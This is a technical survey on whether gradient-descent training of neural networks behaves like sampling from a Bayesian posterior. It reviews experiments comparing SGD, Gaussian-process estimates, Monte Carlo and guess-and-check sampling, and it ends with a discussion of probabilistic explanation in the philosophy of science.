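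On other data the agreement ranged from nearly perfect to partial. For a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, a single function made up over 99% of both samples. For the film reviews, the functions found in both samples held 54.1% of the probability under P_B and 77.0% under the optimiser's distribution, though this comparison used only 2,200 trained networks and 50 test reviews. With only 1,000 MNIST training images instead of 10,000, the functions in the Gaussian-process sample accounted for only about 40% of the training runs. Agreement was closest where the data left a few functions with most of the probability. Where the probability is spread over more functions, two finite samples will have less in common even if they come from the same distribution, so low overlap alone doesn't show that the distributions differ.

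### Batch size, learning rate and choice of optimiser

P_B doesn't depend on the optimiser, so any difference in results from changing only the optimiser's settings is a departure from the sampling account. Mingard and colleagues varied the batch size (the number of examples used for each gradient estimate), the learning rate (the size of the steps) and the optimiser. The table shows the average test error on MNIST with cross-entropy loss. Adam, Adagrad, Adadelta and RMSprop are all variants of SGD that adjust the step size for each parameter.

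| Optimiser | Batch size | Average test error |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 32 | 1.13% |
| Adam | 128 | 2.20% |
| Adam | 512 | 2.67% |
| Adam, learning rate four times higher | 512 | 2.14% |
| Adam, 64 more passes without training errors | 128 | 1.73% |
| Adagrad | 128 | 2.63% |
| Adagrad, 64 more passes without training errors | 128 | 2.19% |
| Adadelta | 128 | 1.23% |
| RMSprop | 128 | 1.02% |

All these distributions correlated strongly with P_B. Yet the worst setting made more than twice as many errors as the best, a difference that is easy to miss on a logarithmic plot of probabilities spanning many orders of magnitude. Raising the learning rate compensated for the larger batch, giving the most probable functions almost the same probabilities as with the smaller batch. With mean squared error loss, however, larger batches gave fewer errors.

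The 64 extra passes brought the optimisers' distributions closer to P_B and lowered the error. A run that stops at its first pass without errors has only just entered the region of parameters that fit the data, so continuing may let it reach parameters more typical of that region.

These differences are much smaller than the gap between any of these networks and random guessing, which would have a 50% error rate. Mingard et al. therefore argue that the posterior explains why overparameterised networks generalise at all, and that the optimiser matters mainly for explaining why tuning improves them.

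Much of the research on the benefits of SGD is about tuning. Keskar and others found that small batches improved accuracy by up to 5%. Plain gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step and so has no batch noise, generalises nearly as well when it converges. Batch noise therefore can't be the main reason that networks generalise. This doesn't rule out a bias common to all gradient methods, which only the comparison with P_B addresses.

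Max-pooling keeps only the strongest signal in each small patch of an image. Adding it to the convolutional network raised the probability of the network's most accurate function under both Adam and P_B. The posterior predicted this improvement because the tuning changed the network rather than the optimiser.

### Training on noisy labels

The match broke down when the researchers randomised 20% of the MNIST training labels. With 50 test images and 100,000 samples, the functions that both methods found accounted for 99.3% of P_B but only 24.3% of P_SGD. So training reached almost all the functions that the posterior favours, but about three-quarters of the runs ended at functions that never appeared in the Gaussian-process sample.

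The trained networks also mislabelled 13.4% of the test images, compared with 5.80% for the Gaussian process. With clean labels and a test set of the same size, the figures were 2.64% and 3.22%. Limited sampling might explain part of the missing overlap, but not an average error more than twice as high. In this case gradient descent generalised worse than random sampling would have, and the posterior did not predict the spread of its outcomes.

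The calculated posterior was also less biased when some labels were random, and accurate functions outweighed the far more numerous inaccurate ones less strongly. Mingard and his co-authors expected a weaker match in such conditions, based on their explanation of the match on clean data.

### Basins and volumes

Their main argument compares two regions of parameter space for each function. The basin volume is the probability of the parameter settings that compute the function, and it determines P_B. The basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the optimiser usually ends at the function, and it determines P_SGD. The two need not be equal, but if volumes vary by many orders of magnitude, a function with a much larger volume will probably have a larger basin of attraction too.

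Suppose gradient descent can make a function up to 1,000 times more or less common than its volume implies. This distortion can't reverse the order of two functions if one has 10^20 times the volume of the other, but it can if the ratio is only ten. The argument therefore depends on a strong bias, which is why the authors thought random labels would weaken the match.

The argument also assumes that the distortion is modest and the starting points are spread over parameter space in roughly the same way as the prior. If every run started from the same point, the prior would be little help in predicting where the runs ended. Even when both assumptions hold, the argument predicts only a rough correlation and doesn't explain why the probabilities on MNIST agreed to within a factor of ten.

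### Langevin dynamics

Another argument comes from statistical physics. A particle that slides downhill while random kicks push it in all directions follows the Langevin equation:

$$d\theta = -\nabla U(\theta)\,dt + \sqrt{2T}\,dW$$

U is the height of the landscape, dW is a random kick, and T is a temperature that sets the strength of the kicks. After a long time, the probability of finding the particle at θ is proportional to e^(−U(θ)/T). If U is the negative logarithm of the posterior density (the loss summed over the examples, plus a term for the prior) and T is 1, this distribution is the Bayesian posterior. SGD resembles such a particle because its random batches add noise to each step.

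According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), SGD approaches a tempered posterior (one with T different from 1) if the steps are small, the batches are small compared with the training set, and the gradient noise changes slowly across parameter space. For a given training set, the temperature is then proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. That fits the Adam runs in which a fourfold increase in the learning rate offset a fourfold increase in the batch size. But real SGD noise is stronger in some directions than others, which changes where the parameters settle.

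Time is a bigger problem. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that even SGD with the right noise would need an unrealistically long run to sample the posterior. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) adds that the order in which the noise goes to zero and the time goes to infinity matters. With a little noise and infinite time, the particle can escape from any valley and reach the posterior, but with no noise it can remain forever in a valley near its starting point. Mingard and colleagues stopped most runs at the first pass without errors, long before any equilibrium, and they advise caution with this analogy.

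Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, tried to repair the argument. They found that late in training the parameters drift more slowly than a Langevin particle would, so they modelled SGD as diffusion through a porous material, with some regions easier to reach than others. In their theory, SGD settles locally into a version of the posterior that gives more weight to accessible regions, which they offer as the explanation of the 2021 results. To test it, they trained many small networks on an artificial two-dimensional problem and grouped the solutions into clusters. SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did, but the two distributions agreed almost perfectly after the theory's correction. They fitted the scale of this correction to the SGD results, so the agreement is weaker evidence for the theory. They also assume that SGD approaches a steady state, and their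 theory doesn't fully cover Adam.

### The arrival of the frequent

The argument that Mingard and his co-authors find most promising comes from evolutionary biology and does not require equilibrium. Genes map to physical forms much as parameters map to functions. Many gene sequences produce the same form, and some forms have vastly more sequences than others. Schaper and Louis (*The Arrival of the Frequent*, 2014) found in computer models of evolving populations that the chance of a mutation producing a given form is roughly proportional to the form's share of all sequences. Common forms therefore tend to appear first, and selection can act only on forms that have appeared.

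Biologists have since seen this pattern in nature. According to *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, drawing RNA sequences at random closely predicts how often different folded structures occur in living things, even though a random draw ignores natural selection. For RNA of 100 letters, the most frequent structures are estimated to be over 50 orders of magnitude more common than the least frequent. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* extends the argument to biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins evolved on a computer.

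Applied to training, the argument is that a run stops at the first acceptable function it reaches, and reaches functions with large volumes first. This fits how most of the 2021 runs ended. But it assumes that a run reaches functions roughly in proportion to their volume. Unlike random mutations, each step of gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, so a run could consistently head towards functions with small volumes. Mingard and colleagues call the analogy intriguing and leave it for further work.

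### Networks of finite width

The Gaussian process describes infinitely wide networks, but Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) proved in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* that the posterior of a finite network approaches the Gaussian-process posterior as its layers grow wider. This supports using the Gaussian process to estimate P_B for layers of 1,024 units, though a proof about the limit doesn't show how large the error is at that width.

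Infinite width doesn't make P_SGD equal to P_B, however. As a very wide network trains, its outputs change according to a second kernel, the neural tangent kernel, which includes contributions from the weights in every layer. The random outputs before training vary according to K, which lacks those contributions. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) concludes that, as a result, a wide network fully trained with squared error is not a sample from any Bayesian posterior. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), a survey, likewise reports that no choice of prior would make it one. If only the last layer trains, however, the two kernels are equal, and training an infinitely wide network from random starting points performs exact Bayesian inference, as *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) shows. But the earlier layers then keep their random initial weights.

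The MNIST experiment measured this gap. In ten million draws, the distribution based on the neural tangent kernel never produced functions that made up 34.2% of the SGD runs and 22.5% of the Gaussian-process draws. Its average error was 1.69%, between those of SGD and the Gaussian process. The theoretical difference therefore affected which functions appeared much more than it affected average accuracy.

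Mingard and colleagues also compared SGD with the exact posterior of a finite network. They trained the earlier network with seven binary inputs on 32 of the 128 possible inputs, and sampled the posterior by guess-and-check with ten billion random settings. For every target they tried, SGD's probabilities correlated with the exact ones and were similar in size, although with cross-entropy loss SGD made the most probable functions about twice as probable as the posterior did. The targets were all functions that random networks produce fairly often, since otherwise no random setting would have fitted the training data. Later work has applied random search to larger networks.

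These results don't show what happens when a network must learn useful features, the patterns that its hidden layers detect. The kernel K is fixed before training, so it doesn't adapt to the data. Its success on MNIST suggests that this task needs little adaptation, and the two distributions could differ more on tasks that need more.

### Small tasks with two classes

The 2021 experiments used two classes, at most 100 test examples and tasks on which networks made few errors. The method requires few errors because if networks got 30% of the test images wrong, training runs would produce so many different functions that almost none would repeat. Mingard and his co-authors acknowledge that the optimiser may have a larger effect on harder problems. They found similar agreement when they repeated the MNIST comparison with a different set of 100 test images, but that doesn't show whether the agreement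 holds on harder tasks.

The test images also came from the same source as the training images, so the comparison can't show whether the two distributions would agree on unfamiliar inputs.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* calls the claim that training samples from the Bayesian posterior likely false for real-world networks. It proposes a weaker claim, that the architecture makes simple functions abundant and the optimiser only has to sample low-loss parameter settings without much bias. This version doesn't require the training and posterior probabilities to match for each function, and the evidence from 2021 fits it well.

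### Sampling finite networks by Monte Carlo

The most direct challenge came from sampling the posterior of realistic networks. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) did this for a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and a text classifier on film reviews. They used a Monte Carlo method, which moves through parameter space in random steps designed so that the time spent in each region is proportional to its posterior probability. The averaged predictions of the sampled networks were worse than those of a single network trained with SGD.

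Cooling the posterior, which means raising its density to the power 1/T with T below 1, improved predictions. At T = 1/10, this amounts to counting each training example ten times. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose clearly once T fell below 1/10. If training were a draw from the ordinary posterior, averaging many draws should have beaten a single run, so these results look like evidence against the sampling account.

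Wenzel and his co-authors looked for the cause of the effect. Their sampler agreed with a more exact method on small networks, and changing the batch size didn't remove the effect. They suspected the prior, which was a standard bell curve for every weight. Random networks drawn from it put nearly all images in the same few classes, but changing the spread of the weights didn't solve the problem.

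A year later, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) reached a different conclusion in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle sliding over the posterior and corrects for errors in the simulation. On 512 specialised processors, they sampled 720 networks for CIFAR-10, using as much computation as more than 60 million passes of ordinary training. With no cooling, the networks' average prediction was more accurate than that of either a single SGD network or an average of 50 trained networks.

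They attributed most of the earlier result to data augmentation (training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image). When they reran the earlier team's code without augmentation, the benefit of cooling disappeared. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) reviews later studies and reports that the usual way of adding augmentation gives the data too little weight, so the posterior fits them too loosely. Cooling compensates for this. At least one study found that the effect persisted when augmentation was handled more carefully, and the review concludes that the effect has several causes, which all seem to involve fitting the training data too loosely or overestimating the noise in the labels. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) also finds that augmentation can strengthen the effect.

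The dispute over cooling is about whether the posterior predicts well, not whether SGD samples from it. Izmailov and colleagues also made a more relevant comparison. If P_SGD equals P_B, the average prediction of many trained networks should match the average over the posterior. On CIFAR-10, an average of 50 trained networks chose the same class as the Monte Carlo average on 91.5% of test images. One Monte Carlo run agreed with the other two on 94.0%, which is about the most agreement any method could be expected to reach. The distributions were therefore close but measurably different, at least in their averages, on a ten-class task much harder than the binary MNIST problem.

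The difference was larger on test images damaged by noise, blur and similar effects. Agreement fell to 79.3%, against 86.0% between Monte Carlo runs. The 50 trained networks together classified 77.0% of the damaged images correctly, while the Monte Carlo average got only 70.9%, slightly worse than a single SGD network. All these networks had been trained on undamaged images. The posterior had predicted better than the trained networks on undamaged test images, so how closely SGD matches it depends on the images used for the comparison.

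These tests compare averages, and two distributions can have the same average prediction for every image but differ in which mistakes occur together. No one has compared the two distributions function by function at this scale. According to *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025), the experiment by Izmailov and his co-authors was still the largest of its kind, and its network was far smaller than those in commercial use.

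## Networks found without gradient descent

Apart from one problem with seven-bit inputs, the 2021 comparison of SGD with the posterior used an infinitely wide network to estimate P_B. Guess-and-check redraws all the parameters of a finite network until they fit the training data, so each network it finds is an exact draw from P_B(f|S) for that architecture. If gradient descent also draws from the posterior, networks from the two methods should be about equally accurate on new examples. A consistent gap in accuracy would prove that the distributions differ, but equal accuracy wouldn't prove that they match, because different functions can make equally many mistakes.

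Guess-and-check takes too many draws to work on large training sets. Labelling images by coin flips would fit n examples from two classes with probability 1/2^n, which is about one in 4.3 billion for 32 examples. A random network may do better or worse than coin flips, but the number of draws needed still grows exponentially with the size of the training set. With ten classes, each extra example multiplies the number of draws by roughly ten. Researchers have therefore used guess-and-check on image tasks with a few dozen examples at most, and have borrowed methods from statistical physics for larger training sets.

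### The proposal of 2022

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2022), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, proposed the volume hypothesis to explain why guess-and-check finds networks that generalise. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 parameters, to tell apart two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images, given between 2 and 32 training examples. They drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The network could in principle fit the training images and misclassify all 10,000 test images. Yet the networks found this way generalised about as well as those trained by SGD, and much better than linear models.

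This comparison depended on how the team grouped the networks. Multiplying all the weights in a layer of a ReLU network by ten doesn't change its labels, but it lowers the cross-entropy loss if the network already labels every training image correctly. The raw loss is therefore a poor way to compare two networks that both fit the data. Chiang and colleagues rescaled each layer's weights to a standard size before calculating the loss, then compared only networks with similar rescaled losses. In slides on the work, they acknowledge that SGD does much better without this grouping, because most guess-and-check networks have higher losses.

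Comparing networks only within a loss group is a large concession, because the volume hypothesis is about all the parameter settings that fit the training data, and most of them lie in the high-loss groups. The comparison shows whether SGD-trained networks do better than random networks with equally low loss, but sampling from P_B would rarely produce those random networks.

For larger training sets and more classes, the team used other gradient-free methods, such as pattern search, which changes one parameter at a time. The resulting networks also generalised about as well as those trained with SGD, but the team noted that these results don't directly support the volume hypothesis. A search that improves one network step by step does not sample parameter space in proportion to volume.

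### Initial weights and margins

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) repeated the experiment and attributed the apparent tie to poor initialisation of SGD. When the initial weights lie between −1 and 1, LeNet's outputs are so large that its loss is close to zero as soon as it labels every training image correctly. The gradients then nearly vanish, and SGD hardly changes the weights any further. Standard practice is Kaiming initialisation, which scales the weights according to the size of each layer.

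Each method produced 2,000 networks that fit the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original initial weights, average accuracy on test images was 83.6% for SGD networks and 82.8% for guess-and-check networks. Better initial weights raised SGD's average to 96.3%. The guess-and-check average didn't change, because the scale of a ReLU layer doesn't affect the predicted labels.

Peleg and Hein also objected to the rescaled loss. Dividing by the size of the weights accounts only roughly for how sharply a network's output can change, and how roughly depends on the network's width. They divided instead by the steepest slope they measured at any training or test image. The result approximates the margin, which is the distance from an image to the nearest point where the network's answer changes. Among guess-and-check networks with the same rescaled loss, wider ones looked better under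 the original method and worse under the new one. Peleg and Hein therefore based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no rescaling.

A further experiment started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had already found. These networks already labelled every training image correctly, but further training with SGD improved their test accuracy in almost every case. The final networks did not differ in loss or accuracy from networks that SGD trained from ordinary starting points. Guess-and-check accepts any network that gets the labels right, however narrowly, whereas SGD on cross-entropy keeps pushing the training images away from the decision boundary.

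In the 2021 experiments, by contrast, extra passes through the training data after the first perfect fit brought the optimisers closer to the estimated posterior. These experiments used 10,000 training images, so a network was much less likely to fit them narrowly and still generalise badly.

Peleg and Hein conclude that functions that generalise well occupy a small volume among the parameter settings that fit the training data. This is true if "well" means 96% accuracy. But the typical fitting network still got 82.8% right after seeing 16 images, when guessing would get 50%, so volume accounts for 32.8 of the 46.3 percentage points that SGD gained over guessing. The volume hypothesis, as stated so far, doesn't specify how accurate a network must be to count as generalising well, and whether the evidence supports or refutes it depends on that choice.

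### Wider and deeper random networks

Wider networks usually generalise better when trained with SGD. Peleg and Hein varied the width of a LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network to test whether the volume hypothesis could explain this. With SGD, generalisation improved with width on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. With guess-and-check, it barely changed, apart from a slight improvement for the narrowest LeNets on CIFAR-10. The probability that a random network fitted the training data also stayed constant. In these experiments, the benefit of width came from the optimiser.

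Each added layer, by contrast, made guess-and-check worse, while SGD either got worse or stayed the same, so Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture. Deeper networks also fitted the training data less often, which they take as a sign that random deep networks compute more complex functions. It could also mean that deep networks more often put every image in the same class, which would be a simpler function that doesn't fit the data. Peleg and Hein expect depth to help when there is more data, but guess-and-check can't be used to test this.

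### Why a typical fitting network can generalise

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) gives a theorem on when guess-and-check should work. It assumes that a smaller network, the teacher, labels every input correctly. Guess-and-check draws larger networks, the students, at random until one fits N training examples. The probability that a random student computes the teacher's function, written p̃, is the prior P(f) of the correct function.

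A random student matches the teacher about once in 1/p̃ draws, so guess-and-check will usually stop by then, having considered at most about 1/p̃ functions. It drew these without looking at the data. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs gets N random examples right with probability (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). If N is large enough that e^(−εN) is much smaller than p̃, none of the bad functions among the 1/p̃ candidates is likely to fit. The full proof gives an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ whenever

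$$N > \frac{-\ln \tilde p + 3\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

This theorem allows the student to produce any function and uses the prior to limit the candidates, whereas the textbook theorem restricts which functions a learner can produce.

The next step is to show that p̃ isn't too small. Take a student network with 784 inputs, 1,000 hidden units, one output and no biases, whose 785,000 weights can each take 16 values, including zero. Suppose the labels come from a teacher network with ten hidden units. The student computes the same function as the teacher if ten of its hidden units have the teacher's 7,840 incoming and 10 outgoing weights, and its other 990 outgoing weights are zero. This fixes 8,840 weights and leaves the other 776,160 free, so p̃ is at least 16^(−8,840).

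For an error under 10% with 99% confidence, the formula requires about 245,000 examples. Applying the same reasoning to every function the student can compute would require nearly 22 million. Doubling the student's width doubles its parameters but raises the requirement by only 11%, so learning with a large network isn't much harder than with a medium one. This roughly agrees with Peleg and Hein, who found that results changed little with width.

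The bound is loose, since MNIST has only 60,000 training images and networks learn it from far fewer. It also guarantees nothing until εN exceeds −ln p̃. After that, the share of bad networks among those that fit the training data shrinks exponentially as the data grow. So the theorem doesn't conflict with the poor results from 16 images, and it suggests that guess-and-check should improve with more data. The theorem assumes a narrow teacher, which is another way of assuming that the target is simple, and it applies to randomly drawn networks, not to those trained with SGD.

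### Estimates from molecular dynamics

The Boltzmann entropy of a gas is the logarithm of the number of arrangements of its atoms that have a given energy, and physicists have methods for estimating it without listing the arrangements. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied the idea to a small network that classified points arranged in spirals, defining entropy as the logarithm of the volume of parameter space with a given loss or accuracy. Among parameter settings that fit the training points, those that filled the most volume had very high test accuracy, which rose with the network's depth.

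*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended this to four tasks. The researchers treated a network's parameters as the positions of atoms and its loss as their energy, then used molecular simulation to estimate the entropy at each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the test performance that took up the most volume in parameter space was generally better than that of networks trained by SGD. The journal version (2026) reports that this advantage was larger in narrower networks, and that in one of the four tasks it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

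Here, typical networks that fit the training data generalised better than the ones the optimiser found, which is the opposite of Peleg and Hein's result. The volume hypothesis only requires typical networks to generalise well.

Related experiments studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and starts to generalise only much later in training. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares the memorising network to a liquid that cools too quickly to crystallise and becomes glass. In that account, gradient methods lower the loss so fast that the network gets trapped among parameter settings that fit the training data but don't generalise. The researchers found a larger high-entropy advantage on these tasks than on the earlier ones, and an experimental optimiser based on their sampling method removed the delay in generalisation.

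*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) tests how durable the solutions are by making networks that have learned an arithmetic task memorise new, noisy data. The high-entropy networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while networks trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, fell to about 75%. Networks that score equally well on a test set can therefore behave differently under further training. These are small networks on artificial tasks, where it is unusually easy for gradient descent to memorise before generalising.

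### The Wang-Landau method

Pakman and colleagues tried to explain the disagreement with a method that Fugao Wang and David Landau devised in 2001 for physical systems. They used networks whose weights can only be −1 or 1, so volume is a count of weight settings. Their base model, a small convolutional network, had 75,958 weights and so 2^75,958 possible settings. The density of states g(A,Q) is the number of settings that label exactly A training images and Q test images correctly.

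Nearly all random settings have poor training scores, so ordinary sampling would never reach the ones that matter. The Wang-Landau method instead takes a random walk through the settings and makes the walk avoid scores it has visited often. It begins with the same estimate of g for every pair of scores, an empty tally of visits, and a factor f of about 2.718. Each step then goes as follows:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, between three and nine in these experiments.
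2. Run the new network on all the training and test images to get its scores A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with the probability below, or otherwise keep the old weights.

$$\min\left(1, \frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right)$$

4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current scores by f, and add one visit to their tally.

Suppose one pair of scores has 1,000 times as many settings as the pair next to it. An ordinary random walk would spend 1,000 times as long at the first pair. Once the estimates reflect this ratio, the walk accepts only one in 1,000 proposed moves from the pair with fewer settings to the pair with more, so it visits both equally often. Even visits are therefore a sign that the estimates are right. When every pair has at least about 80% of the average number of visits, the method clears the tally and replaces f with its square root, which makes later corrections finer. Pakman and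 his co-authors stopped after taking the square root 17 times.

To make the work feasible, they ran four or six walks in parallel, each on its own GPU and restricted to a different but overlapping range of scores. Neighbouring walks occasionally swapped networks. They also considered only networks with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a band ten percentage points wide around the peak. Even so, the runs with 600 training images took between 304 and 645 hours.

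### Thirty to six hundred examples

They estimated the test accuracy at which g(A,Q) peaks among networks that label every training image correctly. The counts fall so quickly on either side of the peak that a network drawn at random from this group would almost certainly have close to that test accuracy. The table compares this estimate with the accuracies reached by gradient descent on the whole training set at each step and by SGD on small batches. All figures are test accuracies of the base model on ten classes, in per cent.

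| Data | Training images | Typical fitting network | Gradient descent, all examples | SGD, small batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

With 30 MNIST training images, a typical network that fits them beats random guessing by 18.5 points, and gradient descent adds another 30.2. With 600 images, the typical network beats random guessing by 65.0 points, and gradient descent adds 13.5. So the volume of parameter space accounts for less than half of gradient descent's improvement over random guessing on the smallest training set and for most of it on the largest.

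The gap never closed, even for the deeper and wider models that Pakman and his co-authors also tested. With 600 images, gradient descent was still at least 5.4 points ahead in every case. The gap narrowed mostly between 30 and 300 images, and for the deeper model on MNIST it grew again between 300 and 600. On Fashion-MNIST, it narrowed partly because gradient descent did not improve with the last 300 images.

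On MNIST, the typical fitting network made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. A gap in percentage points tends to shrink as both methods approach perfect accuracy, so these six pairs of numbers are weak evidence that the two methods would eventually become equally accurate.

The small-batch runs usually did worse than those using every example, so batch noise can't be the source of the advantage here either.

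Binary weights are another reason for caution. Gradient descent can't take small steps between −1 and 1, so the team used a workaround that updates a continuous copy of each weight and uses only its sign to compute outputs. The gap could be larger or smaller for ordinary networks, which have continuous weights and a better-behaved optimiser.

Pakman and his co-authors suggest that the earlier studies disagreed because Peleg and Hein had little data and Yang's team had a lot. The trend in the table supports this explanation for Peleg and Hein's result, but it is doubtful for Yang's, because his team used only 250 training images on MNIST. There, the typical fitting network scored about 76% against about 68% for SGD. With 300 images, Pakman's team found the opposite, with SGD ahead in all three models.

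But the two networks were very different. Yang's MNIST network had 362 parameters, barely more than one per training image, and the high-entropy advantage is known to fade as networks get wider. SGD also did worse in Yang's test than in the one by Pakman's team, where it reached 78.3% with the base model. Nobody has yet varied network size, weight type and amount of data separately, so the cause of the disagreement is still unknown.

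### Theorems on width and depth

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, which is simple enough for proofs. The network is a product of matrices, sometimes with a nonlinear function between them, and the task is to reconstruct a whole table of numbers from a few measurements of it. The depth is the number of matrices, and the width is the size of the inner ones. They proved that guess-and-check generalises worse as width grows and better as depth grows. They call the result for width the first canonical case in which guess-and-check is provably inferior to gradient descent. So for these networks the volume hypothesis holds when the network is deep relative to its width and fails when it is wide relative to its depth.

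For example, suppose a two-by-two table has 1 and 2 in its top row and 3 and a hidden entry in its bottom row. If the table has rank one, meaning one row is a multiple of the other, the hidden entry must be 6.

When two random matrices with a very large inner dimension are multiplied, each entry of the product is a sum of many small random terms, so by the central limit theorem the four entries approach independent Gaussian variables. The three visible entries then give no information about the hidden one, and a random network that fits them will have an arbitrary value there. In the Gaussian-process calculation, the kernel between the visible and hidden entries is zero.

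A product of many small random matrices is nearly rank one, because repeated multiplication stretches some directions far more than others until one dominates. Random networks built this way that fit the visible entries usually put a value close to 6 in the gap, because depth biases them towards simple tables and the hidden table happens to be simple.

Image networks differ from this example because their kernels don't vanish. Two pictures of a 7 have similar pixels, so a random network's outputs on them vary together even at infinite width. This may be why increasing width didn't hurt guess-and-check in the experiments on images, and why the wide networks of Pakman's team did slightly better than their base model in five of six comparisons.

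The results on depth are harder to reconcile. Depth helped in matrix factorisation and in Zhang's spirals, hurt in Peleg and Hein's experiments, and had mixed effects on binary networks. Adding a layer changes the prior, and whether the new prior is better depends on the target.

### When the optimiser matters

Experiments largely support a weak version of the volume hypothesis, that an overparameterised network can generalise to some degree without gradient descent. In the image experiments, which used no optimiser, a typical network that fit the training data did far better than guessing, even with only 16 or 30 examples. The exception is wide matrix factorisation, where the random network has no useful bias to begin with.

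A strong version of the sampling view holds that the optimiser adds little. This is false for very small training sets, where proper gradient descent beat random sampling by 13 to 30 points in the main experiments. The claim becomes a better approximation with more data. At 10,000 images, SGD was almost as accurate as the Gaussian process in the 2021 comparison, though that was on an easier two-class task and with an estimated posterior. Buzaglo's theorem gives a reason to expect this trend, because more examples rule out the bad functions that a random draw might hit.

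The size of the training set isn't the only thing that matters. In the 2021 comparison, noisy labels made SGD much less accurate than the Gaussian process. In experiments by Yang's team, the optimiser also made predictions worse. When a typical network that fits the training data already predicts well, an optimiser has more ways to worsen predictions than to improve them, and a comparison may mainly show how well someone tuned the optimiser.

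Pakman and his co-authors stress that they define the hypothesis by the share of networks fitting the training data that also generalise. Other work, including *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, instead measures the volume of the region around a particular trained network, which has different uses.

### The distance to language models

None of these experiments came near the scale of a language model. Pakman's team, for example, sampled networks with up to about 150,000 binary weights and used at most 600 training images, while a large language model has billions of parameters and trains on trillions of tokens (word fragments). Faster computers can't make guess-and-check practical at that scale, because the number of guesses it needs grows exponentially with the amount of training data. The Wang-Landau method avoids this exponential growth, but it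 needs hundreds of millions of steps, each with a full pass over the training and test sets.

The definition of the posterior would also have to change. The same opening words can continue in many ways, so no setting of a language model's parameters predicts every next token correctly. Buzaglo and his co-authors show that their argument still works if guess-and-check accepts any network whose training error is below some threshold, but the posterior would then depend on the threshold chosen.

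The gap shrank with more data but hadn't closed at 600 images, so concluding that the optimiser hardly matters for language models, which have much more data, would be a long extrapolation. How much data counts as plentiful also depends on how complicated the target is, and the rules behind human text are far more complicated than the difference between a 0 and a 7. Language models may have plenty of data for grammar and very little for a rare skill or an unusual situation. If so, the optimiser could matter little for grammar but a great deal for the rarer cases, even within one model.

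## What a probability explains about one run

Suppose an engineer trains a network once and estimates from many other runs that the resulting function had a 3% probability. It isn't obvious that this figure helps explain why the run produced that function. Philosophers of science have argued about such questions since the 1960s, usually with coins, diseases and radioactive atoms as examples.

### Probable and improbable outcomes

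Carl Hempel began the debate over probabilistic explanation with a 1962 paper that Wesley Salmon, in *Probabilistic Explanation*, calls the first systematic treatment of the subject. For Hempel, an explanation gives grounds for expecting the event. In the simplest case, it is a law that all F are G, and x is F, so x is G. Salmon (1971) gives a statistical version, in which almost all F are G and x is F, so x is very probably G. This leads to Hempel's high-probability requirement, that a statistical law explains an event only if it makes the event highly probable.

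Some training runs easily meet Hempel's requirement of high probability. In the 2021 experiments, over 99% of one network's runs on Fashion-MNIST ended at the same function. On MNIST, a few tens of functions together had 90% of the probability, averaging a few per cent each. Under that requirement, a run that ended at one of the less common functions has no explanation.

Richard Jeffrey objected that we understand a random outcome by understanding the process that produced it, and we understand that process equally well whatever the outcome. Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, supports this with a wheel of fortune that has 99 red stops and one black. It would be odd if we could explain why the wheel stopped on red but not on black. Hempel's requirement also leaves each particular red stop unexplained, although the wheel can only give red by halting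 at one of them. Jeffrey made an exception for outcomes so probable that we can treat them as certain. Railton rejects the exception, because if the explanation lies in the process, the size of the probability shouldn't matter.

Salmon also held that a correct probability explains an outcome whether the probability is high or low, according to Woodward (2025), *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*. In the 27-setting example, the perceptron rule ended at "always 1" from 14 of the 27 starting points (52%) and at "x₁ and x₂" from one. Hempel could explain neither outcome, because he required a high probability and even 52% hardly counts as one. For Jeffrey and Salmon, we understand both outcomes equally well once we know the rule, the training example and the distribution of starting points.

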